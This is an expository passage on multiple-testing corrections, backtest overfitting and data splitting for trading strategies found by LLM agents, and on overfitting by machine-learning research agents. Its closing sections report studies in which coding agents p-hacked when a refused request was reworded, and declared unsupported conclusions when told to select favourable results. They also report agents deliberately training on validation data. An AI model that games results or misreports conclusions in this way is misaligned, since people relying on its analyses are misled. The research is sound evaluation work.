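A subtler weakness is that the threshold depends on the measured spread of the trials. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) proves that adding a trial with an exactly average result usually lowers the threshold. The extra trial increases $N$, which raises the threshold slightly, but it also multiplies the measured variance by $(N-1)/N$, which usually lowers the threshold by more.

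In the example above, adding 200 near-copies with average results would reduce the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.26 and the threshold from 1.14 to 0.75. The strategy would then pass, because its score would rise from 0.79 to just over 0.95, even though its returns are unchanged and the search was three times as large.

### How many trials were there?

Almost every correction depends on the number of trials, which researchers rarely know. Harvey and Liu accept that the analyst has to use judgement, because nobody observes the whole history of tests. Even someone with a complete log has to decide what counts as a trial.

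Xu and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with four possible prompts and three memory settings. The developer runs each of the 12 configurations five times, for a total of 60 runs. There are 12 candidates if the developer picks the configuration with the best average, but up to 60 if the developer picks the best single run. The log also has to include failed candidates, changes made after seeing returns, and decisions about when to stop.

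Readers often can't correct published results for multiple testing. Xu and colleagues point out that the averages in published tables aren't enough to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, which also requires the length, skewness and kurtosis of the chosen strategy's return series and the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials.

When the number of independent trials is uncertain, an analyst can calculate the largest number at which the strategy would still pass. For the strategy with a ratio of 1.5, that number is 12 if the standard deviation stays at 0.45. An analyst who believes the search included more than 12 independent trials should withhold approval, and doesn't need to know whether the true number was 50 or 500.

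Correlation makes the count harder to pin down, because similar trials count for less than independent ones. Gençay measured the overlap in searches of about a hundred trials by agents running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. By one measure, the trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. A second measure uses the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between trials:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}$$

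This gave typical values between 14 and 32 for searches on US shares. The choice between such measures can change the conclusion about a strategy. With the standard deviation still at 0.45, the example strategy scores 0.79 if the analyst counts 100 trials, 0.92 with 23 and 0.97 with 7.

Another approach is to group similar strategies and count the groups instead of the individual trials. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups, combined each group into one portfolio, and used the spread of the nine portfolios' Sharpe ratios to help set a threshold. The chosen strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, below the threshold of 0.11, and a deflated score of 0.40. It failed even with this lenient count, and counting all 2,304 trials as independent, with the same spread, would have lowered the score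 to about 0.02.

An analyst can test a strategy using both the lowest and the highest plausible effective number of independent trials. If the strategy fails with the lowest number or passes with the highest, the dispute over how correlated the trials are doesn't affect the result. If the result differs between the two, the evidence is not strong enough to settle it, and a bootstrap test on the full return histories is a better choice than any single effective number.

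### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) evaluates the process of choosing a strategy, rather than the strategy itself, by estimating how often the strategy that looks best on one part of the data falls below the median of all the candidates on the rest. The method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, starts with a table of returns that has one row per date and one column per strategy, and splits the rows into an even number of equal blocks without changing their order.

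A small example shows the steps. Suppose an analyst has tested four strategies and cut the history into four blocks, with these returns in percent:

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | −2 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 5 | 2 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks. For each choice, the analyst finds the strategy with the highest total in the chosen blocks and checks its rank in the other two.

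| Blocks used to choose | Winner and its return | Blocks used to judge | Winner's rank and return there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | W, 7% | C, D | Last, −3% |
| A, C | Z, 5% | B, D | Last, −1% |
| A, D | W, 6% | B, C | Last, −2% |
| B, C | X, 5% | A, D | Second, 5% |
| B, D | X, 6% | A, C | Second, 4% |
| C, D | Z, 7% | A, B | Last, −3% |

The winner ranks in the bottom half in four of the six cases, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. The winners average 6% in the blocks used to select them and exactly zero in the others. Strategy X has the best total over the whole history, but a strategy with one lucky block usually wins over short periods.

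The full method replaces the total return with a Sharpe ratio or any other score. It turns the winner's rank $r$ among $N$ strategies, counted from the worst, into a logit:

$$\omega=\frac{r}{N+1},\qquad \lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

A logit at or below zero means the winner did no better than the median. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits where this happens. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases, which gives 12,870 splits. With four years of daily data, each block then covers one quarter.

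Bailey and colleagues use the number of splits, 12,870, to calculate an error of less than half a percentage point. This overstates the precision of their estimate because it treats the splits as independent. The splits all rearrange the same 16 blocks of data, so the estimate could be very different for another four years of the same market.

If every strategy is worthless, the strategy that performs best in one half of the data should fall below the median in the other half about 50% of the time. A value near 50% therefore means that choosing the best backtest is no better than picking at random. In one simulation, Bailey and colleagues obtained values near 100% for 100 worthless strategies because they had adjusted each strategy's Sharpe ratio to be exactly zero over the whole period, so any strategy that did well in one half had to do equally badly in the other.

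They also applied the method to the 8,800 calendar rules from the random price series in the previous section. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. They then created a second series with a real effect, in which prices tended to rise in the first five days of each month. The best rule for this series had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%.

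However, a high rank doesn't mean that a strategy makes money. If all the candidates lose money, the one that loses least ranks first. Gencay found an example in a search by an agent running on GPT-4.1. The best of about a hundred strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search and 0.18 on later data. Yet the probability of backtest overfitting was 1%, because most of the other candidates were losing money and the winner still easily outranked them.

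Bailey and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended also reporting the probability of loss, the share of splits where the winner has a negative result on the data used to judge it. In the example with four strategies, it is also four out of six. It was 53% for the random price series and 13% for the series with a real effect. The probability of loss still wouldn't have exposed a strategy whose edge disappeared only after the period the blocks cover.

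The opposite error is also possible, where the probability of overfitting is high even though all the candidates are good. This happens when they are about equally good, because the winner's rank in the other half of the data is then mostly luck. Harvey and Liu note that their own corrections could accept every strategy in such a group. A high value is a reason to doubt that the winner is better than the other candidates, and an investor could respond by holding several of them.

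The choice of columns also affects the result. Leaving out failed trials misstates the winner's rank, and adding strategies that are bound to fail makes the winner look reliable. Bailey and colleagues say that if an optimiser uses each result to choose its next attempt, the table should contain only the final strategy from each search. An agent that revises its strategy after every backtest works this way, so a table of all its attempts may give too favourable a value.

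Finally, the method assumes the backtests are sound. If they leave out trading costs or use information from the future, the error appears in every block, so the strategy can pass both this test and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

### Splitting data in time order

A developer can also skip the correction by testing on held-out data, provided that nobody uses that data to choose a strategy. In many fields, the standard way to hold out data is to assign observations to training and testing at random. This works if the observations are independent. In financial data they usually aren't, and a random split can then make pure noise look predictable.

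Suppose a model predicts a share's return over the next 20 days and the developer has one observation for each day. The outcomes for two neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so their correlation is 0.95 even if the daily returns are independent. If the developer puts a random 20% of days in the test set, about 96% of test days have at least one neighbour in the training set, because $1-0.2^2=0.96$.

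A flexible model can identify such a neighbour from slow-moving inputs, like a 200-day average price, and copy its outcome. On those days it would have an R² of about 0.90, since $2\times 0.95-1=0.90$. It would have no skill in real trading, because the outcomes for neighbouring days wouldn't be known yet.

Splitting by date removes most of the problem, but the last training outcomes still overlap with the test period, so the developer has to leave a gap at least as long as the forecast. With 20-day forecasts and a test that starts in January 2020, the last training observation should come from about the beginning of December 2019, so that its outcome is complete by then. In a walk-forward test, the developer repeats this each year, training on everything up to the gap and testing on the year after it.

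Some designs also train on data from after the test period to make fuller use of a short history. They need a second gap, between the test period and the later training data, because inputs such as a 50-day average still include test-period prices for another 50 days.

Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation also breaks the time order, since it often chooses a strategy on later blocks and tests it on earlier ones. This is acceptable for fixed rules, where the aim is to see whether their ranking is stable, but not for an agent that learns as it goes. Xu and colleagues point out that a prompt revised with later feedback can't be replayed on earlier dates as if it had already existed.

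A chronological split provides only one test period, which may have been unusually favorable or unfavorable to the strategy, and it leaves less data for the search. Harvey and Liu note that with 1,000 daily observations, an equal split may cause the search to miss real strategies, while holding out only 100 days leaves too few to confirm any it finds.

Gencay held out the nine years from 2017 to 2025 for one set of tests because a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 needs a little over eight years to produce an expected t-statistic of 2. Researchers know roughly what happened in the held-out years, even if their program hasn't used that data. Harvey and Liu therefore argue that no test on historical data is truly out of sample.

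### What strict corrections cost

A strict correction rejects many real strategies. For example, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and ten years of data has about a 47% chance of passing when tested alone at the 5% level. If it is one of 100 strategies tested with a Bonferroni correction, it needs a t-statistic of 3.48, and its chance of passing falls to about 6%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 52 years of data, compared with 22 for a single test.

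The usual limits on the probability of overfitting can reject even a real effect that researchers put into the data. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting any strategy whose probability of overfitting is above 5%. When they simulated a price series with a real monthly effect, the backtest had a probability of 13%. It would have failed their limit, yet they present it as a case in which the method correctly recognised a valid backtest.

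Limiting the false discovery rate rejects fewer real strategies, but the standard is still demanding. Harvey and Liu consider a strategy with an annual volatility of 10% and twenty years of monthly returns. To be significant at the 5% level, it has to earn 4.4% a year if it is the only strategy tested, and 7.4% a year under the Benjamini–Yekutieli method if it is one of 300.

Harvey and Liu tentatively suggest combining two approaches. The analyst screens strategies on the first part of the data with a lenient threshold, such as a p-value of 0.2, and tests the survivors on the rest. The analyst separately applies a multiple-testing correction to the whole history and keeps only the strategies that pass both. The lenient threshold keeps the screen from eliminating too many good strategies when the first period is short, and the correction still rejects weak ones.

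How strict the correction should be depends on how much a mistake costs. If an agent can try a strategy with a small sum and stop when it disappoints, a false discovery loses little money, so a loose limit on false discoveries makes sense. A stricter limit makes sense when the agent will commit most of a fund, because missing a real but modest edge would cost less than investing in a false one.

Running fewer trials is the other way to keep the chance of recognising a real strategy. Gencay notes that a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the results, faces almost no deflation. The strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 has a 47% chance of being recognised if an analyst proposes it in advance for reasons that don't come from the same data, but it loses most of that chance if an agent finds it among 99 others.

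## What happens when an agent runs the search

When an AI agent runs the search, a correction for multiple testing works only if something counts the agent's trials. In 2026 two researchers built systems that count trials automatically and let language models search for trading strategies. Almost every strategy they tested failed. Agents that search for better machine-learning methods also try many versions on the same data, but their improvements usually hold up on new data.

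### Limiting and recording what an agent tries

The model in Gencay's system builds a strategy by calling tools instead of writing code. With these tools, it can add an input variable, such as the past year's return, combine variables into a signal, and choose how to turn the signal into holdings. A program checks every call against a list of permitted variables and settings. Nothing on the list uses future information, so the model can't build a strategy that uses tomorrow's prices. If a call is invalid, the program returns an error and the model can correct the call.

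The checks also helped the agent produce valid strategies. Without them, all 60 strategies a model produced had invalid names or settings. With them, 99 of 100 proposals from GPT-4.1 and 80 of 100 from Claude Sonnet 5 were valid.

Every valid strategy goes through the same backtesting program, which adds it to a permanent record. This record supplies the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios. Researchers need both figures to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio and usually have to guess them.

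*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar system. The model fills in a short form with an entry time, a condition on earlier prices, and one of two kinds of options trade. An earlier version accepted Python code, but the code could do things that the evaluation program wasn't designed to handle. The standard set-up uses a coding model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

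Zhang's system rejects duplicates and near-duplicates before testing them, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. Padding a search with near-copies can make the deflated Sharpe ratio test easier to pass, and this rule makes such padding harder. Each entry in the record also contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes or deletions are detectable.

Such a record still can't count the earlier trials behind ideas that the model took from published work on the same years.

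### A hundred strategies tested on later years

Gencay gave GPT-4.1 daily data on 453 large US companies and asked for 100 strategies, with a rotating set of hints such as momentum or low volatility. The search used data from 2017 to 2021, and the held-out data covered 2022 to 2025. The record contained 102 trials, including a few comparison strategies.

The best strategy bet against recent price moves, took account of unusual trading volume, and updated its holdings monthly. Its Sharpe ratio in the search period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares equally. The luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, which gave a deflated score of 0.86, below the required 0.95. On the held-out data, the ratio fell to 0.18. The strategy gained 4.7% in four years, while holding all the shares gained 40.8%.

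Four years is too short to confirm a modest edge, though. Over that period, a strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1 to be distinguishable from zero, and even a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a ratio of only 0.67. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14, which excludes 1.69 but not a modest edge.

Claude Sonnet 5 searched more widely than GPT-4.1, using 39 combinations of variables compared with 22. Claude's best strategy had a ratio of 0.44 in the search period and −0.33 afterwards, with a deflated score of 0.18.

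Gencay also ran a shorter search five times with GPT-4.1, recording 18 trials each time. All five runs chose a strategy that trades on sudden increases in volatility, and all five strategies made money on the held-out data, with ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. These results are weaker evidence than five independent successes would be, because three of the strategies were nearly identical and all five were tested on the same four years. Their ratios were also close to the 0.60 from holding all the shares. Their deflated scores were between 0.15 and 0.29, so none passed.

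*VST* (2026), another study of agents that search for trading signals, is more encouraging. Its system's signals had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.346 on held-out data, while the median for every competing method was below zero. A median is less vulnerable to selection than the single best result. But the study compares individual runs and warns that most of the variation lies between runs, so repeating the experiment could rank the methods differently.

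### What the overfitting probability missed

The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1% for the search that produced GPT-4.1's winner, so it gave no warning. It did give a correct warning in a second experiment, in which the agent searched for strategies on 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, using data from 2007 to 2016. The best strategy had a ratio of 0.37, and the probability of overfitting was 80%. From 2017 to 2025, the strategy lost 21%, with a ratio of −0.23.

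Gencay counts this as a successful prediction, but the evidence is weak. Across four of the agents' searches, the probability was 1%, 11%, 51% and 80%, and the winning strategy did badly on later data every time. The winner of the 11% search had already lost money in the search period. With no successful strategy for comparison, these cases can't show that a high probability separates bad searches from good ones. The 80% figure also came from only about 20 candidates.

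The second experiment included a strategy with random holdings, which gained 23% over the nine held-out years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 and a confidence interval from −0.06 to 1.18. With slightly better luck, it would have met Gencay's standard for certification, which requires an interval entirely above zero. Its lack of skill was visible in the search period, when its Sharpe ratio was −0.57 and its deflated score was below 0.001.

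Holding equal amounts of the 39 funds met the standard, with a ratio of 0.71, and so did holding the S&P 500 fund, with 0.85. A well-known momentum strategy failed even though it gained 55% over the same nine years, because its ratio of 0.49 corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.5.

A strategy designed by a person can fail in the same way. Gencay tested a set of rules from his own trading on a gold fund. Because the rules were a single hypothesis chosen in advance, their results faced almost no deflation for multiple testing. The rules gained 34% from 2007 to 2016. From 2017 to 2025 they lost 13%, while the fund itself gained 257%.

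### Leaks that pass the tests

Gencay tested whether statistical corrections can detect look-ahead leakage by building a strategy with access to each share's return one day in advance. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 on the held-out data. Its deflated score was 1.00, and it also passed the test for backtest overfitting.

These tests check whether a result could be due to luck, and this one couldn't. A ratio of 34.7 is obviously suspicious, but a smaller leak would be harder to notice. If a faulty variable raised a worthless strategy's ratio to 3 over five years, the strategy would easily pass the threshold of 1.21, and some investors would believe the result.

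Zhang's system tested 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market. Only one passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was meant to predict. A list of permitted variables therefore prevents leaks only if the data for each variable comes from before the period being predicted. Such a list also can't remove what a model learned about later years during training.

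### Held-out data that an agent can use once

Zhang divides the historical data into three consecutive periods, called discovery, validation and holdout. To pass a stage, a candidate must meet every condition on a fixed list, such as making money after costs, making money at higher costs, and having enough trades. The system also resamples whole weeks of results and requires the lower bound on average profit to be above zero. At most three candidates move from discovery to validation.

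The system opens the holdout only once. It permanently records the holdout as used before reading the data, so there is no second attempt even if the program then crashes. This prevents a developer from trying several versions on the holdout and keeping the best.

In one campaign, a language model looked for trades in options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. On the thirteenth run, it proposed selling a put spread on Mondays and Tuesdays if the payment was more than 10% of the spread's width. The seller of a put spread receives a payment at the start and loses money, up to a limit set by the width, if the fund falls far enough by the end of the day.

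| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit, as a share of width | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule did even better in validation than in discovery, so a system with only two stages would have accepted it. It met eight of nine conditions in the holdout but lost money in one half of the period, so the system rejected it.

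Six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. If these are annual ratios, the standard error of each six-month figure is about 1.4, so a rule with a true ratio of 2 would show 0.26 or less about 11% of the time. The holdout result is a good reason not to trust a ratio near 3, but it doesn't prove that the rule is worthless. The same noise made the 3.34 in validation weaker evidence than it seemed.

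A one-use holdout also depends on careful records. When Zhang was ready to open this one, the file with the exact specification was missing. Before reading the new data, Zhang reconstructed the specification and confirmed that it reproduced the discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. Without that check, Zhang might have tested a slightly different rule, which could have amounted to another trial.

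### When a rule and its opposite both pass

Zhang also tested a grid of 232 simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds. Four passed discovery, all based on the price change over the previous 20 days. They included both buying after a fall and buying after a rise. If both work, the direction of the price change adds no information. The funds had gained value during discovery, so buying them tended to make money whichever rule was used. Three of the rules went on to validation and failed every performance condition.

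The profits came from a rising market rather than a lucky choice of rule, so correcting for the number of trials doesn't solve this problem. Zhang now reads each condition together with its opposite. For some options trades, the system also subtracts the profit that the market's movement explains. One overnight trade on the S&P 500 had passed every validation condition with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but the index's rise accounted for 56% of the trade's profit, and the rest wasn't reliably above zero.

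A refinement that seems sensible can also make a strategy worse. Selling put spreads on an S&P 500 fund every day had looked promising, so Zhang tried skipping the day after any move of 1% or more. This weakened the results in every test. The large losses came on the first day of a market shock, usually after a calm day, so the rule didn't avoid most of them, and it skipped the days just after a shock, when selling options was most profitable.

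Of about two dozen campaigns, two produced a result that survived. In one, shares with a larger proportion of trades made away from public exchanges had lower returns over the next 1, 5 and 20 days, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8. This relationship was negative in every year from 2021 to 2026. In the other, the shares that fell most on days of a market-wide crash tended to recover.

The search alone is unlikely to explain the first result. A t-statistic of 3.1 has a p-value of about 0.002, which stays just below 5% when multiplied by 24 campaigns, and a t-statistic of 5.8 would remain significant after correcting for a million tests. The second result, the recovery pattern, is less convincing because it emerged from a campaign designed to test a different idea, that unusual jumps in a share's price continue, which the system rejected. Zhang presents both as research findings, not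 as strategies ready for trading.

### Less overfitting in machine-learning research

A machine-learning research agent edits a training program, trains a model, checks the model's score on validation data and repeats. Like a trading agent, it may keep the best of hundreds of attempts. The validation scores are usually only slightly inflated as a result, although in theory the inflation should be severe.

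In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each of the 324 runs had 100 steps. On a scale where 1 is the full range of a task's score, the agents improved their test results by 0.13 to 0.19 on average. The average gap between improvement on validation data and on test data was between 0.025 and 0.045. This average counts gaps in both directions, so validation improvement can't have exceeded test improvement by more than that on average.

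Human researchers had seen the same thing earlier. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a study that built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. Another study found little overfitting across more than a hundred competitions on the data-science site Kaggle.

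### Why a short description limits overfitting

Bertran and colleagues explain these results by the length of the description that a successful method needs. Suppose the validation data contain $n$ independent examples and each prediction has an error between 0 and 1. For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average validation error differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$:

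$$P(\text{gap}>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now suppose the agent's final choice must come from a fixed set of $M$ possible models. The chance that any of them has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $M$ times as large, which is the same step as in the Bonferroni correction. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for one model and 4.2 points for a million. The limit grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $M$.

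A short description keeps $M$ small. If a message of at most 32 tokens specifies the final model, there are at most as many possible models as possible messages. This bound holds even if the agent trained hundreds of models before writing the message.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with three agents running on Claude Opus. The first searched for a good method using validation scores. The second summarised the method in at most 32 tokens. The third had to train a model from only the summary and the training data. The eight datasets included images, text and census records.

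The researchers repeated this each time the first agent reached a new best score. In 38 of 41 cases, the third agent's model scored higher than the first agent's or within 5% of it. With an empty summary, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's initial attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. They could be short because the third agent already knew standard methods. On one language task, even a 16-token summary was enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8.

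The experiment is more persuasive than the bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the bound for a 32-token message is about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Bertran and colleagues explain that the bound counts every possible string of tokens, including those no agent would write. The 5% margin is also generous, since a model with 89.5% accuracy would count as matching one with 94%. The strongest evidence is that the first agent's scores on validation and held-out data stayed close together on all eight datasets.

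### Feedback of one bit at a time

Bertran and colleagues also limited what the searching agent could learn about the validation data by telling it only whether each new model was better than the best so far, not the model's score. This is a version of the ladder mechanism, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions.

The agent could submit up to 50 models, and the search stopped after seven improvements. All its information about the validation data was a list of yes-or-no answers. The first answer is always yes, because there is no earlier model to beat. By the $j$-th improvement, the other $j-1$ yes answers can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, so the number of possible lists is at most

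$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

For the seventh improvement, $N_j$ is about 14 million. If we divide the 5% error probability equally among the seven improvements and replace $M$ with $N_j$, the limit for 5,000 examples is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. This limit holds however the agent uses the answers, provided that nobody changes the budget afterwards.

For the five classification datasets, a tighter formula gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, the agents did as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores, or slightly better. The good changes in these tasks were apparently large enough for an agent to find without exact scores.

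### Overfitting on purpose

The same agents could overfit when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation performance by any means and let them read the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agents had trained their models on the validation data.

The instruction alone may not have caused this, because the agents also had direct access to the answers. On some tasks, the researchers made overfitting easier by adding wrong labels or using fewer validation examples (200 instead of 5,000 on one image task).

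A fresh agent with a summary of only 128 tokens and no validation data failed to match the inflated score at each of the 38 overfit checkpoints, so the check caught every case of overfitting. It also failed to match the score at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which were false alarms.

The check works because the fresh agent can't train on the validation examples, but it wouldn't necessarily expose an overfit trading rule. The rule for selling QQQ put spreads on Mondays and Tuesdays fits in one sentence, and another agent could reproduce its excellent backtest. A short description limits how many rules an agent could have chosen from, but with little data and a weak signal, even a short list contains rules that look good by luck.

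### Noisy scores that look like overfitting

Some earlier machine-learning agents reached their best results early and then got worse as they kept searching, which researchers attributed to overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found another explanation.

The earlier agents scored their own work and could split the data differently each time, so a weak solution could win because of a lucky split. A bug in the scoring code could also produce a perfect score, which no sound solution could beat. The AIRA2 system scores every solution on the same held-out 10% of the data, hides the answers from the agent, and runs the scoring in a separate program. It keeps another 10% for choosing the final solution.

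The researchers tested the system on 30 Kaggle competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The system's average percentile among competitors was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents scored themselves, the averages were 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of searching didn't help. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate the benefit of the new scoring at 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the differences between these averages.

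Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the final solution. Choosing with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing with the unseen 10%. If the agents had been fitting chance features of the search data, the unseen data should have led to a clearly better choice. The chosen solutions were still about four percentile points below the ones that did best on the test data. They caution that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

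They conclude that noise, rather than memorised data, caused the earlier decline. But choosing a solution because it had a lucky split is the same kind of error as choosing the luckiest of many backtests. A fixed split reduces the error because every solution is scored on the same examples, so much of the luck cancels out. The experiment changed the split, the access to answers and the scoring program together, so it can't show how much each change helped.

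### Random validation days in trading

A random split suits the image and text datasets but can badly mislead a trading agent. In December 2026, the EconoTimes article *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* described tests in which AI agents ranked futures contracts by their expected volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. Everesteer, which ran the tests, had removed the contracts' names and the dates. The article doesn't name the models.

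The score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual ranking. When validation used randomly chosen days, the validation score was more than 0.2 higher than the score on private test data in 26 of 28 runs. That is a very large error for a market forecast, because predictions of a share's daily direction that are right 52% of the time have a correlation of only 0.04 with the outcome.

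EconoTimes attributes the gap to neighbouring days having similar inputs and overlapping 20-day returns. When the validation days came in chronological order, the median validation score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private score. When the instructions also required a gap between groups of days, no validation score was more than 0.049 above the private one.

### Why the two domains differ

Part of the difference comes from how much picking the best result inflates a score, compared with the real improvement available. On a gene-expression dataset in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from about 57% on an agent's first attempt to about 75% at the end of a search. With 20,000 validation examples, picking the best of 100 equally good models would inflate the score by at most about 0.8 percentage points, less than a twentieth of that gain. In trading, the best of 100 worthless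 strategies over five years has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.13, nearly twice that of a strategy whose true ratio is 0.6.

The ladder mechanism wouldn't help a trading agent, for the same reason. Suppose the agent predicts whether a share will rise or fall on each of 1,250 days, and the results are independent. At the seventh improvement, the limit on the error in its measured accuracy is 9.4 percentage points, but a forecaster who is right 52% of the time beats chance by only 2 points. Reducing the limit to 2 points would take about 110 years of daily data.

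Changes in the market probably matter too, but these experiments don't show how much. In most of Bertran and colleagues' tasks, the validation and held-out data were random halves of the same set, so a method that worked on one half should work on the other. Gencay and Zhang tested strategies on later years, when a real pattern could have disappeared. The Sharpe ratio could have fallen from 1.69 to 0.18 because the original result was luck or because the market changed.

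*FORESIGHT-9* (2026) reports that rankings of trading agents can change completely under new conditions. It ranked agents on real market history and then in nine simulated futures. The median correlation between the historical ranking and the simulated ones was −0.80, so the agents that did best on real history tended to do worst in the simulations. The historical winner came first in only one of the nine futures. These results depend on how realistic the simulations are, and each simulated ranking includes only a few agents because the 36 agent runs were spread across nine futures.

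Prior knowledge may be another reason. Language models have learned about many training methods that keep working on new datasets, so even their first proposals are often reasonable. They have also learned about many trading strategies, but these strategies' returns tend to shrink after publication as investors copy them. None of these experiments tests this explanation. One test would be to give the same agent a machine-learning task with as few examples and as weak a signal as daily returns. If its best results failed on held-out data as often as trading strategies do, noise alone would be enough to explain the difference.

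## Analysis choices and conclusions that outrun the data

An agent can reach a false conclusion from a single regression, because it must make choices, such as which years to include and how to measure the outcome, and then decide what the estimate means. In experiments from 2026, changing the prompt altered agents' conclusions even when their estimates hardly moved. Agents with the same data also chose different methods, and when they agreed, it was sometimes because they shared a habit or had copied one another.

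### Requests that agents refuse and requests they accept

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below 5%. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues tested whether two coding agents would do this on request. They used data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. Each of their eight prompts paired one of two descriptions of the research with one of four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of agent, paper and prompt.

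*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two AI agents that gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described searching for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents systematically tried alternative specifications (complete sets of analysis choices), and their estimates grew.

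The rewording may have worked because it resembles good practice. Careful researchers also run many specifications, to see how much a result depends on their choices, but they report the whole range of results, whereas a p-hacker reports only the most favourable ones.

The estimates grew most in the studies whose designs gave the analyst the most freedom. The reasoning about the best of many backtests explains why. If an agent tries 100 specifications whose estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$, the largest will be about $2.5s$ above their average. In a randomised experiment, $s$ is usually small, because the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance and controlling for age or income changes little. In an observational study, changing the controls changes which people are compared, so $s$ can be much larger. If $s$ is 0.1 percentage points in the experiment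 and 1 point in the observational study, picking the largest of 100 estimates adds about 0.25 points in the experiment and 2.5 points in the observational study.

Most financial research is observational, so an agent studying what moves share prices usually has plenty of this freedom.

### A verdict that changed without the estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured agents' methods and conclusions separately. They had agents test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT 5.5, each analysed the data 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral, the second described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration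 laws, and the third instructed it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

The table compares the neutral prompt with the instruction to select. A significantly negative estimate favours the hypothesis.

| Agent and prompt | Average share of estimates significantly negative | Runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
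| Claude Code, told to select | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates may have shifted a little, since 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest change. But about three quarters of the estimates still didn't support the hypothesis, and in 90% of the runs the agent concluded that the data supported it. The agent hardly needed to change its methods to find support, because a neutral run produced 53 estimates on average, and around ten of those would already have been significantly negative.

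This tests obedience more than spontaneous bias, because the prompt asked for supporting results. Codex mostly didn't change its verdict when given the same instruction. The stated belief had much less effect on either agent. Claude Code declared support in 5 of 20 runs and Codex in 4, differences that could easily be chance, and the average estimate barely moved. *Intelligence Without Integrity* is less reassuring. It reports that models changed their conclusions in response to cues about the desired outcome, even though the evidence stayed the same and the prompt asserted no belief.

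Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being significantly negative. Only 8 plans did under the instruction to select.

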